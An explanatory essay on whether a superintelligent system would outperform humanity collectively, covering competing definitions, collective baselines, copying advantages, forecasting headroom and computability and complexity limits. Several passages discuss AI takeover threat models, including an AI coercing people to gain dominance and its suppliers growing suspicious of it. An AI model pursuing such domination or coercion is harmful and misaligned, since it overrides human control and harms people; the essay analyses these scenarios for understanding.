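# Would a superintelligent system surpass humanity as a whole, and in which abilities?

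## What a superintelligent system is compared with

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms people across virtually all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, engineering, planning and persuasion. Researchers have no agreed test for it, partly because they disagree about which people the system has to outperform. A program could beat a typical adult at most tasks but lose to a specialist in each of them. Even if it beat every specialist individually, it could still lose to a laboratory, a whole research field, or humanity working together with all its tools.

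The comparison with humanity as a whole matters in debates on catastrophic risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared people living alongside a superintelligent machine to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk that an advanced system is both misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and able to overpower humanity. Whether it could do so depends partly on how it compares with billions of people who can cooperate.

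### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The statistician I. J. Good's definition from the mid-1960s, quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), describes a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". This compares the machine with one person at a time, including the cleverest. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) makes the same kind of comparison, defining a superintelligence as far cleverer than "the best human brains" in nearly every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with other people. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

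By 2014 Bostrom's wording was looser. A superintelligence had to think far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying which humans. The passage, which *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes at length, leaves open how the system works and whether it has conscious experience.

The words "virtually all" allow for exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram of 20 domains, in which an imaginary superintelligence exceeds human performance in 17 and falls short in three. The diagram also shows what the paper calls a savant, a system that is far ahead of people in only two domains. Bostrom calls such a system a domain-specific superintelligence. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go,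 chess and the Japanese game shogi.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. Bostrom compares the speed and quality forms with one human mind, but he compares the collective form with every cognitive system that exists today, including large organisations. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* likewise describes companies as strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence"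 for hypothetical systems far more powerful than present human groups.

The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. Code-breaking, by contrast, is Bostrom's example in a 1998 paper of a job that suits a hundred thousand volunteers' home computers, since each machine can try different keys. Quality matters most for tasks that human minds cannot in practice do at all, and Bostrom's analogy for it is the difference between people and other animals.

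He argued, however, that these differences concern only what each form can do directly. Given time, each could build the others, so they can all achieve the same things indirectly. The argument also applies to people, who could build a superintelligent system themselves given enough time, so a comparison that gives them unlimited time may show no difference in what they and the system can achieve indirectly.

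### From one median adult to all of humanity

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than a superintelligence and roughly matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. It has never had one accepted meaning. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition contains a judgement about which tasks are valuable. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives other kinds of work less weight.

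*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a "typical person" by a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and the same access to tools, and researchers would measure what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues do not require a score above the sample's best, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A random sample of a few thousand adults, for example, would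 probably not include a leading number theorist.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks systems against skilled adults instead. In its table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A general system that outperforms 100% of humans is an artificial superintelligence. Because percentiles rank individuals, this scale compares a system with each human separately, not with what a large group of people can do together.

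Other definitions compare the system with groups. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre describes a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". Bostrom's book uses several thresholds. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the curve in his chart of how machine intelligence might grow passes the level of one human, then the point where the system itself supplies most of the effort that improves it, then the level of all human civilisation, before reaching "strong superintelligence". In discussing how an AI might take over, he says a system has a "superpower" in an area such as strategy or hacking only if, in the words of *Superintelligence 8*, its abilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". Two people who cite Bostrom and agree that superintelligence is coming can therefore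 expect machines of very different power.

### Ten years, tens of thousands of experts, 2010 technology

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026) require a superintelligence to exceed what large groups of human experts, about the size of a research field, can achieve on virtually all tasks. They set AGI lower, at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many of them, as current models already are. They measure a group's achievement by the best that well-coordinated people, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically do, either through the best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Allowing for a single individual matters on tasks where extra people get in each other's way, such as playing one game of chess. The high bar also avoids the need to define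 what counts as one machine. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, and comparing that with one person would be odd.

They then put rough figures on it. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, available in 2010. It should also finish faster, say by a factor of ten or more. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the system would have to produce something better within one year. Nobody will ever run this experiment, so the figures just set an order of magnitude. This type of standard is a collective baseline, meaning the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people can do with stated tools in a stated time.

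The comparison has to specify which tools people have, because better technology and education make people more capable, so human performance changes over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing a superintelligence and then having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues regard this as clearly against the spirit of the comparison, so they fix the date and limit the time and the number of people. They judge that the group they describe could not build a superintelligence first and then have it solve the problem.

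Because the date is fixed, the baseline leaves out tools that experts now use. A mathematician today can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Work on Lean began in 2013, so the experts in the baseline would have only older proof checkers, and they would have no modern language models. A system could beat them comfortably and still lose to the same experts equipped with the AI of 2026. Burnell and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem when they recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. They concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

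Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that doesn't depend on a date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well on its own as it does together with a large group of people. They measure performance with a general intelligence score modelled on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight.

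Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 hard problems and a large group of experts solves 50. The system would win a contest, but if the experts solved ten problems that it missed, the two together solve at least 90, and the system fails the redundancy test. It might fail even if it had solved all 50 of theirs, because the experts and the system working together might solve a problem that neither could solve alone. A system that passes must be at least about as good as the group, because people working with the system could always ignore it and do as well as they would without it.

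Genewein and colleagues expect the redundancy test to set a higher bar than the dated comparison, possibly a much higher one, because people may keep using AI to amplify their own abilities long after AI has overtaken them. They also think the test's definition invites a common oversight. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work to a powerful system, they would still be needed to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete. Genewein and colleagues therefore keep the dated version. Their objection about obsolescence applies more to the test's name than to what it measures, though, and the redundancy test is the more direct way to find out whether people still contribute anything to solving a problem.

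### Search, strategy and the meta-level

Two systems can beat the same group of experts for different reasons, as chess illustrates. The search space of a problem is the set of candidate answers, moves or proof steps that a solver could examine. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, a player who examined everything four moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, would face 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 lines, or 810,000. One way to be stronger is to calculate further and so cover more of this space. But the space grows so fast with depth that a player who calculated ten times faster would see less than one move further ahead.

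Another player calculates no faster but judges positions better, and recognises that only three of the 30 moves deserve attention. She can look twelve moves deep by examining 3¹², or 531,441, lines, which is fewer than the exhaustive player must examine to look four moves deep. Her advantage is her strategy, the plan or heuristic she uses to choose which small part of the search space to examine. It helps only if the 27 moves she discards are bad. The equivalent in mathematics is a proof strategy, such as assuming that a claim is false and deriving a contradiction.

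Meta-level ability is skill at choosing problems, inventing concepts and improving one's own methods, as opposed to solving a given problem. For example, a chess player might invent a new way of studying openings, grouping them by the pawn structures they lead to instead of by the order of the moves. She may play no better in her next game, but over the following years she learns faster than her rivals, and so does anyone who copies the method. Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties includes metacognition, which is related but narrower. It covers a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Metacognition is one of the areas where they find large gaps in existing benchmarks.

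Bostrom's forms correspond only loosely to these abilities. More speed and more minds mainly extend the search, while higher quality should improve strategy and the meta-level. But a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches will also come up with different strategies. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can. It raises this diversity as a possible exception, then replies that one fast system could adopt different approaches at different times.

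Lean automates one part of mathematical work, the checking of proofs. The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and established results. A machine can therefore try enormous numbers of candidate steps without a person reading any of them. Lean does not determine which approach to try first or whether the theorem is worth proving. Among the AI results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The check establishes that the proof is correct, but not how much the machine relied on wide search and how much on a good choice of strategy.

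## The argument over whether civilisation is already the superintelligence

Many sceptics about superintelligence accept that a machine could become cleverer than any single person, but doubt that this would change much. They think people owe most of their power to culture, cooperation and tools that billions of people have built up over thousands of years. On that view, an AI system should be compared with civilisation as a whole, and surpassing the best individual would be only a small step towards surpassing civilisation. Their opponents reply that an AI system could use the same culture and tools, and would also have advantages that no tool can give a person. Most of this debate took place in blog posts and online discussions, and it relies heavily on analogies with animals and geniuses.

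### Lions, tools and institutions

The researchers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor debated the claim that "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann objected that people's real advantage is their weapons, which came from thousands of years of cultural evolution. He argued that a lone human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does, and that billions of past and present people have made each modern person more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge, which nobody has done for lions. Gloor replied that a lion couldn't use the tools anyway. He thinks a species must pass a threshold of intelligence before it can benefit from culture at all.

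Magnus Vinding, whose views the two were partly discussing, goes further than Baumann. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, he counts the human brain as one tool among several, along with upright walking, vocal cords and dexterous hands, and doubts that a single thing called intelligence underlies them. He compares IQ to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a lot but sums up countless separate activities. Nobody fears that a country's GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level. He also thinks world GDP is a better predictor of what a randomly chosen person can achieve than that person's IQ.

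The GDP comparison is a good reason to doubt that intelligence has a single cause, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines could overtake civilisation. A machine could surpass people in many separate abilities even if no single ability underlies them. GDP was also a sum of many activities during industrialisation, and economic growth still sped up sharply.

In a November 2025 talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these have capabilities that individual people lack. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Carmakers couldn't teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers had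 to choose the most relevant information about the wider process, which helped workers improve their own step. Weyl thinks engineers make a mistake when they separate AI from people, because the AI then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, which makes it dangerous, and has no place in production, which makes it less useful.

Weyl sets the bar at what people can do individually, and by that standard a large carmaker is superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues use a collective baseline, the best that a large group can do. Calling civilisation a superintelligence therefore doesn't settle whether an AI system could outperform it. Weyl's point about engineering is more substantive, because it implies that people and AI together will do better than AI alone, which the redundancy test measures. But Kaizen involved no AI, so it can't show how much people would add to a very capable system.

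François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, also locates most human intelligence in civilisation. The blog *Morning Coffee* quotes his conclusion that future AIs could not develop AI greater than themselves, any more than a single human could. The blog replies that developers already run a single language model as thousands or millions of agents, and that these could form a society of their own. In March 2026 Chollet said that machines have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks individuals can get most of these advantages from external tools.

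### Kruel's people with expert systems

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, developed the argument about tools in 2011 and 2012. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), he accepted that expert systems, programs built for one narrow job, beat people at those jobs, but denied that anyone could therefore combine them efficiently into one agent. He suspected that an agent with many abilities has to stay flexible and so performs each of them less efficiently than a stand-alone program would. A person using a specialised tool avoids this problem because the tool stays separate from the person.

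Kruel also interviewed AI researchers for a series on LessWrong. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, a reinforcement learning specialist, gave a human-level AI with a fast internet connection a 1% chance of becoming superhuman within five years. He reasoned that intelligence requires experimenting with the world, which takes time. A comment below the interview is almost certainly Kruel's, since it repeats his post's argument about combining expert systems into an agent. The comment gives the most general form of his claim, which is that nobody has shown that there is a class of problems machines can solve but people with expert systems cannot.

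Kruel's claim is about what people with tools could solve at all. It is nearly true by definition if the tools include general-purpose computers, since people can then run any program that a machine can. If people with tools need 200 years to solve a problem and an AI system needs a week, the claim still holds because both can solve it, but the system has clearly outperformed the people. This is why the collective baseline has a fixed date and a time limit.

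Kruel's trade-off looks weaker now than it did in 2011. An AI agent can call a chess engine or a compiler as a separate program when needed, just as a person would, so it doesn't have to absorb the tool and lose efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This kind of work relies on a general-purpose model using specialised programming tools, the combination Kruel doubted. He also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules, which AlphaZero did in 2017.

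Kruel's other main example was flight. He argued that aircraft still can't match the energy efficiency and agility of birds and insects, so engineers have never achieved flight that is generally better than nature's. He compared a harpy eagle, which can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, with a Boeing 747 freighter, whose maximum take-off weight is almost double its empty weight. A reader replied that small things are relatively stronger than large ones because of how materials behave at different scales, so the comparison is weak evidence about design.

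Aircraft far exceed birds in speed and load but are less agile. Baumann expects AI to be similarly uneven, becoming superhuman in one domain after another, with social skills and big-picture strategy among the hardest. He adds that such an AI could radically transform society while still lacking some of these abilities. It would not meet a definition of superintelligence that requires superiority in virtually all domains, but it could still beat people in the domains that matter.

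### What copying and shared memory add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The table below shows them, with a last column that applies Chollet's claim about external tools to each.

| Advantage | What it allows an AI system to do | Can tools give people the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Partly: a computer can search the books, but a person reads the results at normal speed |
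| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow many lines of thought in parallel | Partly: only for work that people can hand to a program |
| Working memory and memorisation | Memorise large parts of the internet and consider far more at once | Partly: notes and databases store the material, but a person can think about only a little of it at a time |
| Substrate independence | Move to a faster or more efficient computer | No |
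| Lossless replication | Copy itself with its memories, and pause or restore copies | No: each new expert has to train for years |
| Sharing of experience | Pass on full records of experience, or the learning itself between similar copies | Partly: through speech, writing and teaching |

Chollet is right that tools help with storage and calculation. They help less when a person has to understand the result, because everything then has to pass through one human mind at human speed.

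Copying matters most for a comparison with civilisation, because one of civilisation's great advantages is its number of people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year cheaper hardware multiplies the available computing power by about 1.5, rising investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, there would be enough computing power to run 10 billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. If investment stopped growing, they still expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by a factor of at least four a year, or about a million over ten years. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would use up part of the gain.

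A million copies of one AI system may be worth less than a million different people, because copies that start with the same memories and habits of thought will tend to miss the same things. Genewein and colleagues add that a system can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of what another system did, even if the record is complete. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas because they can exchange so little information and so must compress what they know. Machines that can exchange everything may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to have given AI models many human concepts already, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

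An AI system would also need access to what civilisation has accumulated. Baumann thinks this is plausible for knowledge that anyone can read on Wikipedia, but less so for skills that nobody has written down or tools that require a body. He still thinks a smarter-than-human AI would have a decent chance of becoming dominant, for instance by coercing people into doing what it can't do itself. Kruel was more doubtful. He argued that without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would depend on chip makers and the rest of the world economy, and that its suppliers would soon become suspicious.

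Gloor and Vinding disagree about whether better technology makes civilisation easier or harder to beat. Gloor suggests that a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably have run out of electricity before it achieved anything. It would have many more tools available today, and may have more still in a hundred years, so he expects a quick AI takeover to become more likely as society advances. Vinding expects it to become less likely, because the AI's rivals would also have better technology and be closer to the limits of what is possible, the AI would have more to master, and people would know more about the risks of AI and how to counter them.

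Gloor acknowledges that poker partly supports Vinding. He thinks the best players have a smaller edge over average ones than they did a few years earlier, even though everyone has better software, partly because teaching sites spread the best players' methods. But poker is a narrow game in which people have already found most of the easy improvements. Gloor thinks intelligence helps most where a lot remains to be discovered, and that this is true of the real world.

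### Headroom above human experts

The headroom of a task is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. No machine, however intelligent, can outplay someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Some sceptics think extra intelligence would also help little in much of the real world, because it is too unpredictable. For example, small errors in weather measurements grow over time, so forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

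His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The organisers graded the estimates using the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if it happens, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. After the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

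The superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala infers that they didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, so considering moderately more might greatly improve accuracy. According to research he cites, people's mental simulations contain only about three causal factors and six steps, whereas computer models can contain thousands of variables. An AI with a large working memory might also investigate several possible causes at once and combine the results.

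In the same tournament, teams whose members shared information beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala thinks human limits held the teams back, because each member had to read much of the same material and could share knowledge only as fast as people read and write. Copies with shared memories would avoid both problems.

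These results also show how well people can do with ordinary tools and good organisation. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster could beat the superforecasters' 0.07 by much on those questions. There may be more room to improve on longer-range questions, since the accuracy of human political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. But nobody knows how much of that uncertainty better thinking could remove. Sotala himself writes that it is unclear how much better an AI could predict than a person or a group.

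Sotala also replies to Littman's view that intelligence needs experiments. Chess players spend more time studying published games and trying to predict the next move than playing live opponents. AlphaGo, the Go program before AlphaZero, learned from records of human games and from playing itself. Sotala suggests that an AI could test its model of human behaviour in the same way, against the vast record of online conversations. This works for questions that existing records can answer, but they can't supply the result of an experiment nobody has run, so Littman's objection still holds in much of natural science.

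### Chimpanzees and von Neumann

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build power stations. Sotala cites this comparison, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. Evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly, so size alone can't explain the difference, and better "algorithms" must have contributed too.

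Vinding draws a different lesson from chimpanzees. A lone human without culture has little advantage over a lone chimpanzee, so he attributes human achievement to a large set of tools, of which the brain is a necessary part but nowhere near sufficient. Gloor answers that chimpanzees wouldn't get very far even if today's society did its best to educate them. This is a strong objection to the view that culture explains everything, because a species needs the right kind of mind before it can use culture. Vinding can still say that this kind of mind consists of many separate abilities, and that chimpanzees are better than people at some of them.

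Kruel objected that the gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't prove that anything could be as far above humans. A reader of the Littman interview offered an evolutionary reason to expect that something could. The reader argued that people are probably about as bad at physics and engineering as a species can be and still build a technological civilisation, because ancestors who were good enough would have built one earlier. This is plausible, though civilisation may also have had to wait for larger populations or a more stable climate. The argument suggests there is room above the human level, but not how much.

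Chimpanzees show that numbers don't always make up for quality, since a billion of them working for a thousand years would not produce a power station. But the analogy with AI and civilisation is weaker in another respect, because people pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees partly by becoming able to accumulate knowledge over generations, which civilisation already does. An AI system would need some further change of similar importance to get as far ahead of civilisation. Gloor suggests that self-improvement might provide one, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that superintelligent systems sharing what they learn would eventually develop their culture much faster than people do.

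The mathematician John von Neumann is the usual example of how much minds can differ within one species. Gloor argues that von Neumann's achievements were far out of reach of an average brain, even though other people had the same books and culture. Vinding agrees about the mathematics but doubts that it would have helped von Neumann take over the world. Von Neumann reportedly favoured bombing the Soviet Union immediately, and Vinding doesn't regard this as the thinking of a brain optimised for world domination. He suggests studying the brains of successful politicians instead, though he questions whether their brains are what brought them to power.

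Sotala cites more systematic evidence about exceptional people, from a long-running American study of over 5,000 talented young people. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at a rate of one in 10,000, 19% did. Extra ability still seems to help at the very top of the human range. The study's figures on academic careers are harder to interpret, because universities have a limited number of permanent posts and a cleverer candidate may take one that would have gone to someone else.

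Nobody has compared von Neumann with ten thousand ordinary mathematicians working together, and he relied on the work of many others himself, so his example supports only a claim about individuals. It becomes more relevant to civilisation when applied to digital systems, because an AI system of equal ability could run as a million copies that share what they learn.

### A probability of "0.8+" from six premises

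Below the Littman interview, another commenter answered Kruel with an explicit argument and gave a confidence figure for each step. Several of these figures apply only if earlier premises are true.

1. Over the last hundred years people have created systems to achieve certain goals, called "technology" for short (almost 1).
2. Some technology achieves its goals much better than its closest biological equivalent, as with machines that move freight (almost 1).
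3. Evolution would have needed thousands of years to produce anything equally capable (0.99 or more).
4. Human intelligence is the main reason this technology exists (about 0.9).
5. Technology that can itself develop technology, as human intelligence does, is possible in principle (0.99 or more).
6. Such systems would be significantly better at developing technology than human intelligence is (0.95 or more).

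The product of the four figures less than 1 is about 0.84 (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95). The commenter concluded, with a confidence of "0.8+", that people could in principle build systems significantly better than humans at developing technology.

Kruel rejected the use of exact probabilities for informal arguments. He also thought the freight example proved little, because evolution never selected animals for hauling freight. He pointed to bat echolocation, photosynthesis and human walking as cases where nature still did better. The commenter was confident that engineers could beat nature at these too. Another participant questioned the fourth premise, arguing that technology would not advance twice as fast if everyone thought twice as fast, because building and testing take most of the time. That would also limit how much a faster machine could gain under the sixth premise.

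The fifth premise needs little support in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing, and improved the circuits of chips in production. The sixth is harder to defend because "human intelligence" can mean two things. In the fourth premise it has to mean the combined intelligence of the millions of people who created modern technology. If it means the same in the sixth, that premise is just the claim Kruel disputed, that machines would beat humanity as a whole at developing technology, and its only support is the analogy with freight. If it means the intelligence of one person, 0.95 is easier to accept, but the conclusion is no longer about civilisation. Someone who is 95% confident that a machine could beat one inventor, but only 50% confident that it could beat all inventors working together with their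 tools, would give the conclusion a probability of 0.84 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

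## What computability, complexity and physics allow

Kruel said that nobody had shown a class of problems that machines can solve but people with software cannot. The theory of computation gives a precise version of this claim. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and showed that a universal version of it can run the program of any other such machine. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the same steps by hand, and so could compute anything that an AI system on a computer can.

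People and machines also face the same impossibility results. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the tester can't exist. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from it. A superintelligence could add new axioms, as people could, but the larger set would still leave some truths unprovable.

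These theorems rule out a method that always works, but they don't prevent success in particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration worked out which Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. A more capable system might settle this question for larger machines than people can, so one solver could still be much better than another.

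### Deutsch's universal explainer

The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument about understanding in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. An AI could be a universal explainer too, but then it would not differ in kind from a person. If its only advantages were speed and memory, people could get those from computers, as they have long got them from pencil and paper.

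Critics reply that people aren't universal in the way a Turing machine is. A universal Turing machine has unlimited memory and can run any program, whereas a brain has finite memory, can't be wiped and loaded with a different program, and may have some built-in ways of sorting the world. AI systems are finite too, but their limits may be much wider. If there is a limit to how large an idea a person can hold, a system with more capacity could have ideas that people can't, which would make it different in kind.

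Unlimited paper would not remove such a limit. The Ackermann function has a short definition but grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. With enough paper, a person could in principle work out its value for 5 and 5 by following every rule correctly, yet learn almost nothing about the result. Similarly, a five-year-old could learn to manipulate logical symbols correctly without seeing why anyone would want to, but couldn't reconstruct a rule after forgetting it.

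How much this matters for humanity as a whole depends on whether a task requires one mind to take in everything. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's model Claude completed in 11 days in 2026. It involved 13 million lines. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need 451 days to read them all. A thousand people could do it in an afternoon, but each would have read only a thousandth of the lines. That would make it harder to notice that two distant parts rely on the same idea, though it wouldn't hinder checking the proof, which Lean does anyway.

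Deutsch may be right that no explanation is permanently out of reach for people, but a collective baseline also has a deadline.

### What a millionfold speed gain is worth

What a system can solve with limited time and memory depends heavily on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If every chess position has 30 legal moves, each extra move of depth multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 30, so examining 10¹² positions covers about 8 moves. A computer a million times faster could examine 10¹⁸ positions in the same time, but would search only about 12 moves ahead.

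Alpha–beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, can save far more. Suppose a player has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply she examines wins her queen, she can reject the move without examining the opponent's other 29 replies, since one good reply is enough to make it a bad move. If she always examines the best moves first, she has to look at only about the square root of the full number of positions. For four moves that means 1,799 positions instead of 810,000, and she still reaches the same conclusion as a player who examined them all. In effect each position now has about 5.5 moves, the square root of 30, so she can look twice as many moves ahead while examining the same number of positions.

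| Positions examined | Depth with no pruning | Depth with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | about 8 moves | about 16 moves |
| 10¹⁸ | about 12 moves | about 24 moves |

To see 16 moves ahead without pruning, a computer would have to examine about 430 billion times as many positions as the original budget allowed. Strategy therefore matters much more than the size of the search in problems like this one. Pruning also makes speed more valuable, because the millionfold gain lets a player who prunes see eight more moves ahead, compared with four for a player who doesn't. But the saving depends on judgement, since a player who always tried the worst moves first would prune nothing.

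When breaking a code by trying every key, a computer that is a million times faster can try a million times as many keys in the same time.

Strategies are also easier to copy than hardware. Alpha–beta pruning takes a few lines of code, and any programmer can use it. If an AI system beat people only because of a method that someone could write down, it would lose its lead once they learned the method. Its lead would last longer if its strategy were trained judgement, stored as billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody knew how to turn it into rules. People could then benefit from the strategy only by running the network, so they would still rely on the AI.

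### NP-hardness as a limit on superintelligence

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size when the best possible method is used. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it fast, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast method that always works.

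A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* thought NP-hard problems might limit how far an AI could improve itself. Designing circuits involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, and managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Both are NP-hard, so an AI designing better hardware and software for itself might soon reach diminishing returns. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities or points, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

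NP-hardness limits people as much as it limits an AI, so it could keep the AI's lead small but can't prevent the AI from overtaking them. The same commenter pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that the cases engineers meet in practice may have enough regularity to be easier. In 2006 a group of researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacture, although the number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits.

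An approximate answer is often good enough as well. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the shortest one. For cities on a flat map, a method by Sanjeev Arora gets within any chosen percentage of the shortest route in polynomial time. High accuracy still takes a lot of computation. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) discusses how the running time of such methods depends on the permitted error ε. In the plane, the running time includes a factor of roughly 2 to the power 1/ε. Ignoring constants, cutting the error from 10% to 5% raises this factor from about a thousand to about a million.

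Sometimes there is a way around a hard problem. Hackers usually get past encryption by guessing an administrator's password, exploiting a bug in the surrounding software, or working out the secret key from how long a calculation takes, and rarely by breaking the underlying mathematics.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments that computational complexity limits AI leave out constant factors, extra resources and the large returns a small advantage can bring. Complexity theory treats methods that take 5n² and 5,000n² steps as equivalent, but in a race to an invention the first would finish in a thousandth of the time. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. Someone who wins 55% of games will win a 101-game match about 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time.

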